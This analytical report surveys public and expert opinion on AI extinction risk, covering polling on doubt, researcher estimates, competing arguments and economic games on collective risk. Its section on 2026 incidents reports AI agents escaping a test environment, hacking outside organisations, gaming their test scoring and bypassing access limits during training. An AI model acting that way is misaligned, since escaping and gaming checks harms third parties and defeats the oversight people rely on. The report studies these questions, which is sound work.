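The largest group is the hardest to classify. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which invited comparison, and many people said little more than that AI was not as bad. Their comparisons often depended on the other kinds of doubt. One person called pandemics and wars over resources "much more realistic threats", which is about probability, while another thought climate change was "a closer problem", which is about time. More than a third of the people who said AI was not yet a threat also named other priorities. If the researchers had asked why the other problems mattered more, most of this group might have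 ended up under "not extinction" or "not yet".

"Not yet" is also ambiguous. Some respondents expected danger in a few years or decades, but others thought today's AI was too weak to worry about and didn't say what they expected from later AI. One person couldn't get a phone assistant to take down text messages reliably. Another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that nothing had happened in the 39 years since. He counted those years as evidence against the danger, although hardly anyone thinks the computers of 1984 could have caused a catastrophe.

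None of the reasons in the table concerns geographic or social distance, such as a belief that AI would destroy only other countries or only people unlike oneself. This supports the argument that people are unlikely to think of extinction in these terms. The remaining competing explanations for their lack of concern are doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen and doubt about when.

Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is because many of these answers mentioned climate change or other progressive causes. Older people were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28% to 19%), though this difference was only just statistically significant.

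Rethink Priorities points out that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing, so they may have invented the reasons they gave after making up their minds. The people who disagreed were also young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not adjust the results to match the population. People who disagreed with the statement were not necessarily unconcerned. Some wanted governments to regulate AI, and some people who agreed may have thought extinction very unlikely but worth preventing.

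### What has changed since 2023

Later researchers have mostly studied who worries rather than why others don't. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and psychology, asked Americans about 16 concerns about AI. Demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the differences in how worried people were. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more worried, and political views made no significant difference overall. Because age, sex and politics explain so little, beliefs about AI may explain a good deal, but Clearer Thinking did not compare the kinds of distance.

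Concern has since come to depend more on politics. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. However, The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that equal shares of Trump and Harris voters, 17% of each, gave Politico's pollsters the most alarmed answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

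Doubt seems to depend on more than the facts about AI. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same events between 2023 and 2026, but only liberals became more concerned. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have believed him. Others may distrust the people giving the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders genuinely believed the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought they were saying so to make their products seem more powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

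Americans have probably become less doubtful that AI catastrophe can happen. In February 2023, Monmouth University asked them how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 55% were very or somewhat worried. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question in September 2026, the figure was 73%. Some of the 18-point difference may come from the pollsters reaching different people, but probably not all of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a commercial firm's account of a few focus groups, suggests a possible reason for the change. Participants found catastrophe implausible until they heard about a real incident.

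Concern may have risen because people like AI less and give gloomier answers to any question about it, rather than because they have less doubt that a catastrophe will happen. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that Americans had also grown more concerned about AI in daily life and more worried about losing jobs to it.

Using AI might make people less concerned about it. In the Chapman survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less, as we would expect if harmless use makes the technology feel safe. But in a late 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of Americans overall. Using a chatbot is different from knowing about AI, and few people may do a lot of both.

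Doubt about whether AI catastrophe will happen may have been the main kind of distance in 2023, but there is less reason to think so now. Among people who rejected the warning that year, it was at least slightly more common than doubt about when catastrophe would happen, and may have been much more common. By late 2026, most Americans accepted at least a moderate risk, so campaigners had fewer doubters to persuade. Doubt about whether catastrophe will happen could still be the main reason the remaining quarter are unconcerned.

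### A study that would test the premise

No published study appears to have measured all four kinds of distance for AI catastrophe, or compared them with the same four for climate change. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask the same people about both risks, using several questions for each kind of distance. The British survey of 2010 had only one question about time.

Comparing climate change directly with AI extinction would also be unfair, because climate change is already happening. Researchers could ask about an ordinary and a catastrophic version of each, such as hotter summers and the permanent collapse of civilisation for climate change, and lost jobs and human extinction for AI. People may doubt both catastrophes but neither of the ordinary harms. In that case, they would be doubting extreme events in general, and the contrast between AI and climate change would come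 from comparing a catastrophe with an ordinary harm.

Respondents should start by naming the most important problems facing the country, before they see any mention of AI, because the mention alone would bring AI to mind. They should then say how concerned they are about each event, and after that how distant it seems.

| Kind of distance | Example questions about an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Doubt | What is the chance that it will ever happen? How real does it seem to you? |
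| Time | If it does happen, when is it most likely to? |
| Place | When you imagine it, where does it begin? How far away does that feel? |
| Social | Who do you imagine it affecting first? How much are they like you? |

The survey should ask about timing only on the assumption that the event happens, so that people don't answer "never." It should also ask how sure people are of their probability estimates and whether they think anything can be done, since people who feel helpless may stop ranking a danger highly even if they don't doubt it.

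The researchers could then run a regression like the one for the British survey, correcting for measurement error. If the kinds of distance correlate about as much as they did in Britain, roughly 1,200 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two standardized coefficients. To test whether that difference is larger for AI than for climate change, they would need about twice as many.

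A coefficient shows how much concern changes with each step of distance, but not how many steps away people think AI catastrophe is. Suppose that people rate its distance in doubt and in time on scales from 0 (here and now) to 10, and that each step on either scale lowers concern by 0.1 points. If the average person is six steps away in doubt and two in time, doubt lowers concern by 0.6 points and time by 0.2, even though the coefficients are equal. For doubt to be the main kind of distance, it would need a sizable coefficient and also the larger product of coefficient and average distance.

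A survey can't show what causes what, so the researchers should add an experiment. They could ask a random third of people to suppose that the catastrophe was certain to happen on the date they had given, and another third to suppose that it would happen within five years if it happened at all, with its probability unchanged. The remaining third would answer without supposing anything. If concern rose much more with certainty than with closeness, and this pattern was stronger for AI than for climate change, the premise would pass its hardest test so far. People aren't very good at predicting how they would feel, so the answers would be only a guide to the effect of real news.

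Researchers who have asked people how worried they are about AI catastrophe, and how likely they think it is, could ask the same people again after the next serious AI incident. If those who became more worried also came to think catastrophe was more likely, doubt was probably holding back their concern. If their estimate stayed the same, something other than doubt was holding it back.

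## Why experts disagree about whether AI catastrophe will happen

In 2023 the median American put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%. That autumn, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, but their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Members of the public who doubt that a catastrophe will happen can therefore find many experts who agree with them and many who disagree.

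### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

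The median and mean differ because some researchers gave very high figures. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who has no idea which researchers to believe, because it gives every estimate the same weight.

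AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About one in ten invitees replied. Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question.

The median doubled in 14 months, but few researchers need to have changed their minds for that to happen. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them say at least 10%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, the share who said at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%.

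The next table compares these surveys with older ones. The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Grace and colleagues collected the 2019 and 2022 figures.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2019 | Much the same | 2% |
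| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Specialists in existential risk | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 10% |

### How the question changes the answer

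In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause a catastrophe, and others how likely it was to cause one because humans couldn't control it. The second can't be more likely than the first, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Yet 51% of those asked the narrower question answered at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the broader one, so the median answers were 10% and 5%. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

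Everyone in the survey also had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and then divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", for which human extinction was the example, was 9%. Both the assumption and the broader category should have made this figure higher than the 16.2% for extinction alone. Seeing four other outcomes may have reminded people of futures they had overlooked when the question mentioned only extinction.

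Researchers were just as inconsistent about dates. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same odds for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction in a way that inflates the risk. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it randomly assigned several versions of the question and that all of them produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that one phrase produced the result, but it doesn't show how much researchers would think about extinction if nobody asked. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Similarly, many voters call extinction likely but don't name AI as a top issue.

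The meaning of "catastrophe" matters even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. But "catastrophe" included events that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a large cyberattack could qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves "extinction" for an event that leaves nobody alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count.

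### Whose estimates to believe

Experts still disagree when they answer the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The panels were small, and the margin of error for the AI experts ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters' short-term record is evidence of good judgement, but nobody's forecasts for 2100 can be checked yet.

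Current and former employees of AI companies have given some of the highest estimates, often with conditions that headlines can easily omit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on keeping AI systems' aims in line with human ones, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

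SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of three leading AI companies who chose to speak publicly. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and admits that safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that risk absurdly high.

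The surveys of researchers may err in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adds that career choices could pull researchers' estimates down, presumably because people who think AI is very dangerous are less likely to build it.

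Academic experts also see less risk and more benefit in AI in general than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 119 academics and 1,110 members of the public rate scenarios from a list of 71, ranging from AI creating jobs to AI seeing humans as a threat. The academics may understand the technology better, or they may like it because they work on it.

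Language models agree with each other much more than experts do. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that these answers are probably not independent judgements, since the models may have learned from the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or similar sources. Chatbot users could easily mistake this agreement for a consensus that researchers have never reached.

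### Why the disagreement lasts

Since no AI catastrophe has happened, experts have to decide what to compare one with. Someone who compares AI with electricity or the car will start with a risk estimate near zero, because no invention has come close to wiping out humanity. Someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher, because humans have driven many other animals to extinction. Both comparisons are accurate about the past, so history can't show which one fits AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, seems to accept this. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, though he thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable.

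Experts also have to judge systems that nobody has built. According to one important argument, progress could speed up more than tenfold within a few years once AI does most research, including research on AI. In 2016, half of the researchers thought this argument was probably wrong and 29% thought it was probably right. By 2023 the median answer was "about even". Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were among those who took up the question in Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

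Researchers who agreed about the speed of AI progress could still disagree about how the resulting systems would behave. The 2023 sample considered eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043 and rated only one, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. That trait is central to Carlsmith's chain of steps towards catastrophe.

Discussion may not bring experts closer to agreement. At the Harvard event about AI risk, 60% of the people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight gave the same answer as before and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to prove much, but people who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

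Climate scientists have an easier task than AI researchers because they can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and the heat in the oceans, and check old forecasts against what happened. They still argue about how much the planet will warm and how soon. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 2.5 and 4 degrees Celsius of warming. Scientists whose estimates fall in that range agree that the planet will warm, but AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe include both 0% and 70%, so they disagree about whether there is any danger at all.

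The contrast between AI and climate change is weaker for the most extreme climate risks. Nobody has seen climate change destroy a modern civilisation, so estimates of that risk also rely on long chains of reasoning. The two may differ more in how much time there is to learn. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has said that people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have that long with AI.

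### The case that catastrophe is very unlikely

Extinction is difficult to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live all over the world, that some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, and that survivors might adapt even if institutions collapsed. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how AI would reach everyone. This is a strong reason to consider extinction less likely than other disasters, and it may help explain the superforecasters' low figure. It is a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of control, because AI systems could hold power over people without killing them.

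The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, which would give people time to notice and fix problems. They also think people can control very capable systems as they control other dangerous machinery, by monitoring them, limiting what they can reach and building in safeguards. In their view, intelligence alone would not give a machine power over humanity.

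Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, their rapid progress is weak evidence of how close we are to systems that could overpower us.

The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible and might arrive soon, but argue that this alone doesn't tell us how much to worry, since many terrible things are possible. In 1910 some people feared the Earth's passage through the tail of Halley's Comet, but by its return in 1986 there was much less talk of danger. Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry based on new evidence from worry with other sources, such as the *Terminator* films. They think ChatGPT was good evidence for worrying a bit more, but that films account for some of the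 increase in worry. They don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so their argument shows how people could come to worry too much, but doesn't show that they do.

In a 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But one of the main arguments for concern is that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, and 54% in the same survey thought this argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

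### The case that it is likely

The most pessimistic argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They see no reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level. They point out that companies grow their systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so engineers can't inspect a system's plans. And they expect that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals its developers gave it will no longer matter. Yudkowsky doesn't give a percentage for the chance of catastrophe. His claim applies if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so he could be sure of the argument and still hope that nobody builds it.

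Some people who don't share this argument's conclusion support part of it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that researchers could not explain in understandable terms how advanced models reach their outputs, and that no technique could provide a quantitative guarantee of a model's safety. Its contributors also called the future of AI "remarkably uncertain" and said they still disagreed about the risks.

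Others think catastrophe is a serious possibility but don't call it the default outcome. Hinton responds to the argument that killing everyone would be difficult by listing ways AI could do great damage, including designing viruses, attacking computer systems and talking people into causing chaos. A designed virus could reach many people whom a local disaster would miss. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

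The two sides differ most over whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, although early designers understood little about why some planes failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become safer in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the first serious failure of a superhuman system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. An expert who expects trial and error to work can therefore accept most of what the pessimists say about today's methods and still put the risk below 1%.

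### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to game it. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training.

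OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development across the industry, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

People who fear a catastrophe see these incidents as an early version of what they had predicted. According to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, they had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and the researchers running OpenAI's test didn't know the break-in was happening. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, says people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy. On this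 reading, the agents showed that large numbers of AI systems can work together towards something their developers never intended.

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that the agents were trying to do well on a hacking test, and that nothing in the findings suggests they sought power over people. Humans discovered the attack, investigated it and stopped some of their own work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A catastrophe would also require the agents to resist correction and to succeed on a vastly larger scale.

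If both sides agreed that such a break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, each expert should double their odds of catastrophe.

| Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.76% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 67% |

The superforecaster in the top row would be right to raise her estimate, but it would still be far below the typical researcher's starting estimate. To bring her to 5%, the evidence would have to be about 14 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The experts may not even agree that it was twice as likely. Someone who always expected clumsy tests of powerful software to go wrong would have predicted the break-in in either world, and should not change their estimate.

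The pauses are also ambiguous evidence. They show that a company can stop when it sees a danger, which is a reason to think it less likely that every attempt at correction will fail. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had reached outside systems, and nothing obliges its competitors to pause. Irving thinks the calls for slower development don't go far enough, and that companies could stop on their own without waiting for each other.

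More AI researchers may now want AI progress to slow. In December 2024, 34% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a change in opinion. A researcher may also want progress to slow while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

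Both sides expect more break-ins that engineers quickly stop, so these would leave the experts about as divided as before. Sceptics would find it much harder to explain agents that hid from their developers or kept resisting attempts to shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares would find it hard to explain several years in which far more capable agents were widely used and accepted correction, unless they thought the agents were still too weak to resist.

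## When low concern is an underreaction

The claim about AI assumes that the public is less concerned about AI catastrophe than it should be. We can judge this against a person's own credence and values, or against the best available evidence. A mother who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing her children, but won't spend a minute signing a petition she expects to help, is underreacting by the first standard. A man who puts the chance at one in a billion because he has never looked into it may meet the first standard but fail the second, because he is responding sensibly to a wrong estimate.

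A person's response to AI risk can be proportionate to their beliefs but not to the evidence, or the reverse. Suppose a teenager comes out of a film sure that AI has a 60% chance of ending the world, but his only response is to support stricter testing of new systems. He is doing much less than his belief would justify, and perhaps about as much as the evidence justifies.

### A game with a known chance of loss

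Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but experimenters can set the probability of a loss in a game and work out what a sensible player would do. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it, with a probability they knew from the start.

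| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average left for someone who gives nothing, if the group falls short | Left for someone who gives a fair share of €20, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The low contributions from players facing a 10% risk don't show that they were complacent. If all six had given €20, each would have finished with €20, but by giving nothing they could have kept an average of €36. Holding back was the better choice for each player and for the group. At a 50% risk, both choices leave an average of €20, though a cautious player would prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing.

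The failures at 90% are harder to interpret. Everyone would have done better if the group had reached the target, and the five groups that missed it came close. A player who held back may have hoped that the others would make up the difference, or feared that they wouldn't. Someone who knew exactly how large the risk was could have held back for either reason, so failing to act doesn't prove that a person has misjudged a danger.

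The same reasoning gives a rough rule for other risks. Suppose someone can give up a share s of everything she has to cut the chance of losing the rest from p to r. On average, she comes out ahead if

(1 − s)(1 − r) > 1 − p

In the game, s is 50% and r is zero, so the left side is 0.5. The right side is 0.1 when the risk is 90%, and 0.9 when it is 10%. Suppose a woman puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks stricter safety rules would cut it to 4%. Under the rule, that reduction is worth up to about 1% of what she has. She would be underreacting by her own standard if she refused to give up 0.1%, but not if she refused to give up 10%.

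The rule leaves out everything she cares about besides herself, and those things could justify a much larger sacrifice. Her values may also be less consistent than the rule assumes. When researchers ask people what they would pay for a public good, the amounts they give often barely rise with the size of the benefit, so she might worry as much about a disaster that would kill a million people as about one that would kill everyone.

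### Doubt about the size of the loss, and about what would prevent it

The players in that game knew how much they stood to lose and how much they needed to give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people know only one of these or neither. They divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 on poker chips, ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

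If all ten students bought 15 chips, each spent €6, got back €7.50 and finished with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each finished with €16. Once a group was on course to buy exactly 150, nobody had a reason to cheat, because dropping one chip would save a student 95 cents but cost them €15.

Some groups knew only that the number of chips they needed was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each chip after the hundredth cut the chance of loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also paid her 5 cents, so she got 20 cents for her €1. The ten students together got €2 from the same chip, so the group would do best to buy all 200, while each member would do best to leave the €1 chips to others.

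| What the group didn't know | Average number of chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Number of chips needed (100 to 200) | 77 | 0 of 10 avoided it |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 avoided it |

Groups did no worse when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but they did very badly when they were unsure how much it would take to prevent it. Of the 20 groups that didn't know this target, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of losing.

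These groups also proposed higher targets than the others, averaging about 166 chips compared with about 150 in the groups that knew what they needed. Most of their members then bought fewer chips than they had promised. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had used their proposals to encourage others to buy. People who call for strong action on a danger and then do little may therefore fully believe the danger is real.

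A little more knowledge might not help. If the number of chips needed could fall anywhere in a range of 20, the last chip would be worth 80 cents to its buyer, still less than it cost. If the range were 15, it would be worth €1.05, more than it cost. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for such a dividing line and found that groups often succeeded when their uncertainty was below it and almost always failed when it was above.

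AI looks more like the games with an unknown target. Nobody knows how much safety research or how long a slowdown would be enough, so a company or country that believes the danger is real can still hope that others will do what is needed to prevent it. None of this involves psychological distance. But these games don't cover people who suspect that there is no danger, because every group that fell short lost at least €10 a head. The game with a 10% chance of loss is closer to their situation, and it shows that they may be right to hold back.

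### Four explanations for a lack of concern

People who hardly think about AI catastrophe might give a pollster the same answer for four different reasons. Only some of those reasons are mistakes, and each would take different evidence to identify.

| Explanation | Standard the person fails | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the chance is low and responds in proportion | Neither, if her estimate fits the evidence | Her concern rises steadily with the probability she accepts, and she treats other dangers of the same size and likelihood in the same way |
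| She treats a small chance as zero | Usually her own | She is no more concerned at 1% than at zero, and then her concern jumps at some higher figure |
| She thinks the chance is substantial but hardly responds | Her own | She won't support even a cheap measure that she expects to work |
| The danger feels unreal, and this lowers her estimate | The evidence | Her estimate changes when she gets the same evidence in a form that doesn't remind her of a film |

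Hypothetical distance is most clearly at fault in the last row. It could also help explain why someone treats a small chance as zero or fails to act on a large one, but so could a habit of rounding, a lack of time or a feeling of helplessness. Someone who thinks the chance is low and responds in proportion may also find the danger remote, but that feeling hasn't caused her to underreact.

To tell whether someone rounds small chances down to zero or responds to them in proportion, researchers could ask what that person would pay to remove a 1% chance of an ordinary loss, such as a flooded kitchen. A woman who insures her kitchen but would pay nothing to remove a 1% chance of extinction from AI doesn't ignore small chances in general, so something about AI must explain the difference.

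Finding out whether a feeling of unreality has lowered someone's estimate is harder. A vivid story might raise the estimate, but it could do so even if the estimate was already right. It would be better to ask her for the chance of each step towards a catastrophe, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and then for the chance of the catastrophe itself. Suppose her answers for the steps multiply to 20%, but she gives the catastrophe a 1% chance. She may have a good reason, such as a belief that long chains of argument about the future tend to fail. If her only reason is that it sounds like science fiction, the feeling has probably helped lower her estimate.

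The 2026 polls can't distinguish between most of these people. The 22% of Americans who told Politico's pollsters they saw little or no risk could have made a careful estimate, rounded a small chance down or dismissed the idea as a film plot. Some people who answer zero must mean only that the chance is too small to bother with. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, explains that on the usual theory of how to learn from evidence, anyone who truly gives a claim zero probability must keep doing so whatever happens. If news of AI agents attacking another company changes such a person's mind, she hadn't truly given catastrophe zero probability.

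In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. This looks like a clear underreaction by their own standards, unless they expect extinction in the distant future or trust neither party to prevent it. They could also have called it "likely" without meaning much by it, since they had nothing to lose by saying so.

Many Americans also want more AI regulation, which polls don't measure when they ask only about top issues. To show that a voter is underreacting, a pollster would have to ask what drawbacks she would accept from a safety measure, such as higher bills or a worse chatbot, and compare her answer with the probability of catastrophe she gave.

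### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) argues that more uncertainty about global warming is a reason for more concern, though people who oppose action on a risk often cite scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act.

Their argument depends on each extra degree of warming doing more harm than the one before. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If the planet is certain to warm by 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to warm by 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is (1 + 25) / 2, or 13. The average rises because 5 degrees of warming does 16 units more damage than 3 degrees, while 1 degree does only 8 units less. The general result, called Jensen's inequality, holds for any curve that bends upwards.

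Lewandowsky and colleagues ran simulations with a more realistic spread of possibilities, again with average warming of 3 degrees. As the uncertainty grew fivefold, the chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2 degrees also rose, to 42.5%, but average damage still increased from about 9 units to about 15, so gambling on a mild outcome would be unwise.

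They also answer the objection that future damage counts for less than present costs. If the planet responds strongly to carbon dioxide, it also warms faster, so the worst damage comes sooner and discounting can't make it negligible compared with milder damage that arrives later. They point out that carrying on as before is a choice, because emissions keep adding to the problem.

This last point applies to AI, since companies go on building more capable systems while people make up their minds. The argument about damage applies only in part. Warming comes in degrees, but AI catastrophe, as a permanent loss of everything, either happens or doesn't, so the expected loss is its probability multiplied by its size. Someone who thinks a 1% chance and a 9% chance are equally likely to be right should therefore be as concerned as someone who is sure that the chance is 5%, so her uncertainty is no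 reason to be more or less concerned.

Uncertainty about how capable AI will become is different, because danger may begin at a threshold. On a scale where systems above 100 could overpower humanity, a forecaster might guess that AI will reach 70 by some date. If her typical error is 10 points, and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing 100 is about 0.1%. If it is 30 points, the chance is about 16%. So a sceptic who thinks dangerous AI is a long way off should worry more if he is unsure of his forecast. If the forecaster's best guess were 130, the same increase in uncertainty would lower the chance from 99.9% to about 84%.

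### Small chances of vast losses

Many people who worry about AI argue that even a small chance of extinction should take priority over almost everything else. Their argument has four steps.

1. People should judge an action by its expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.
2. Human extinction would be enormously worse than other disasters.
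3. There is some chance that AI will cause it, and people can reduce that chance.
4. Reducing it should therefore come before nearly anything else.

The argument works partly because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% means 30 million. Counting future people makes the numbers far larger. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) describes the view that so many people might live in the far future that even a tiny probability of affecting it outweighs all of an action's near-term effects.

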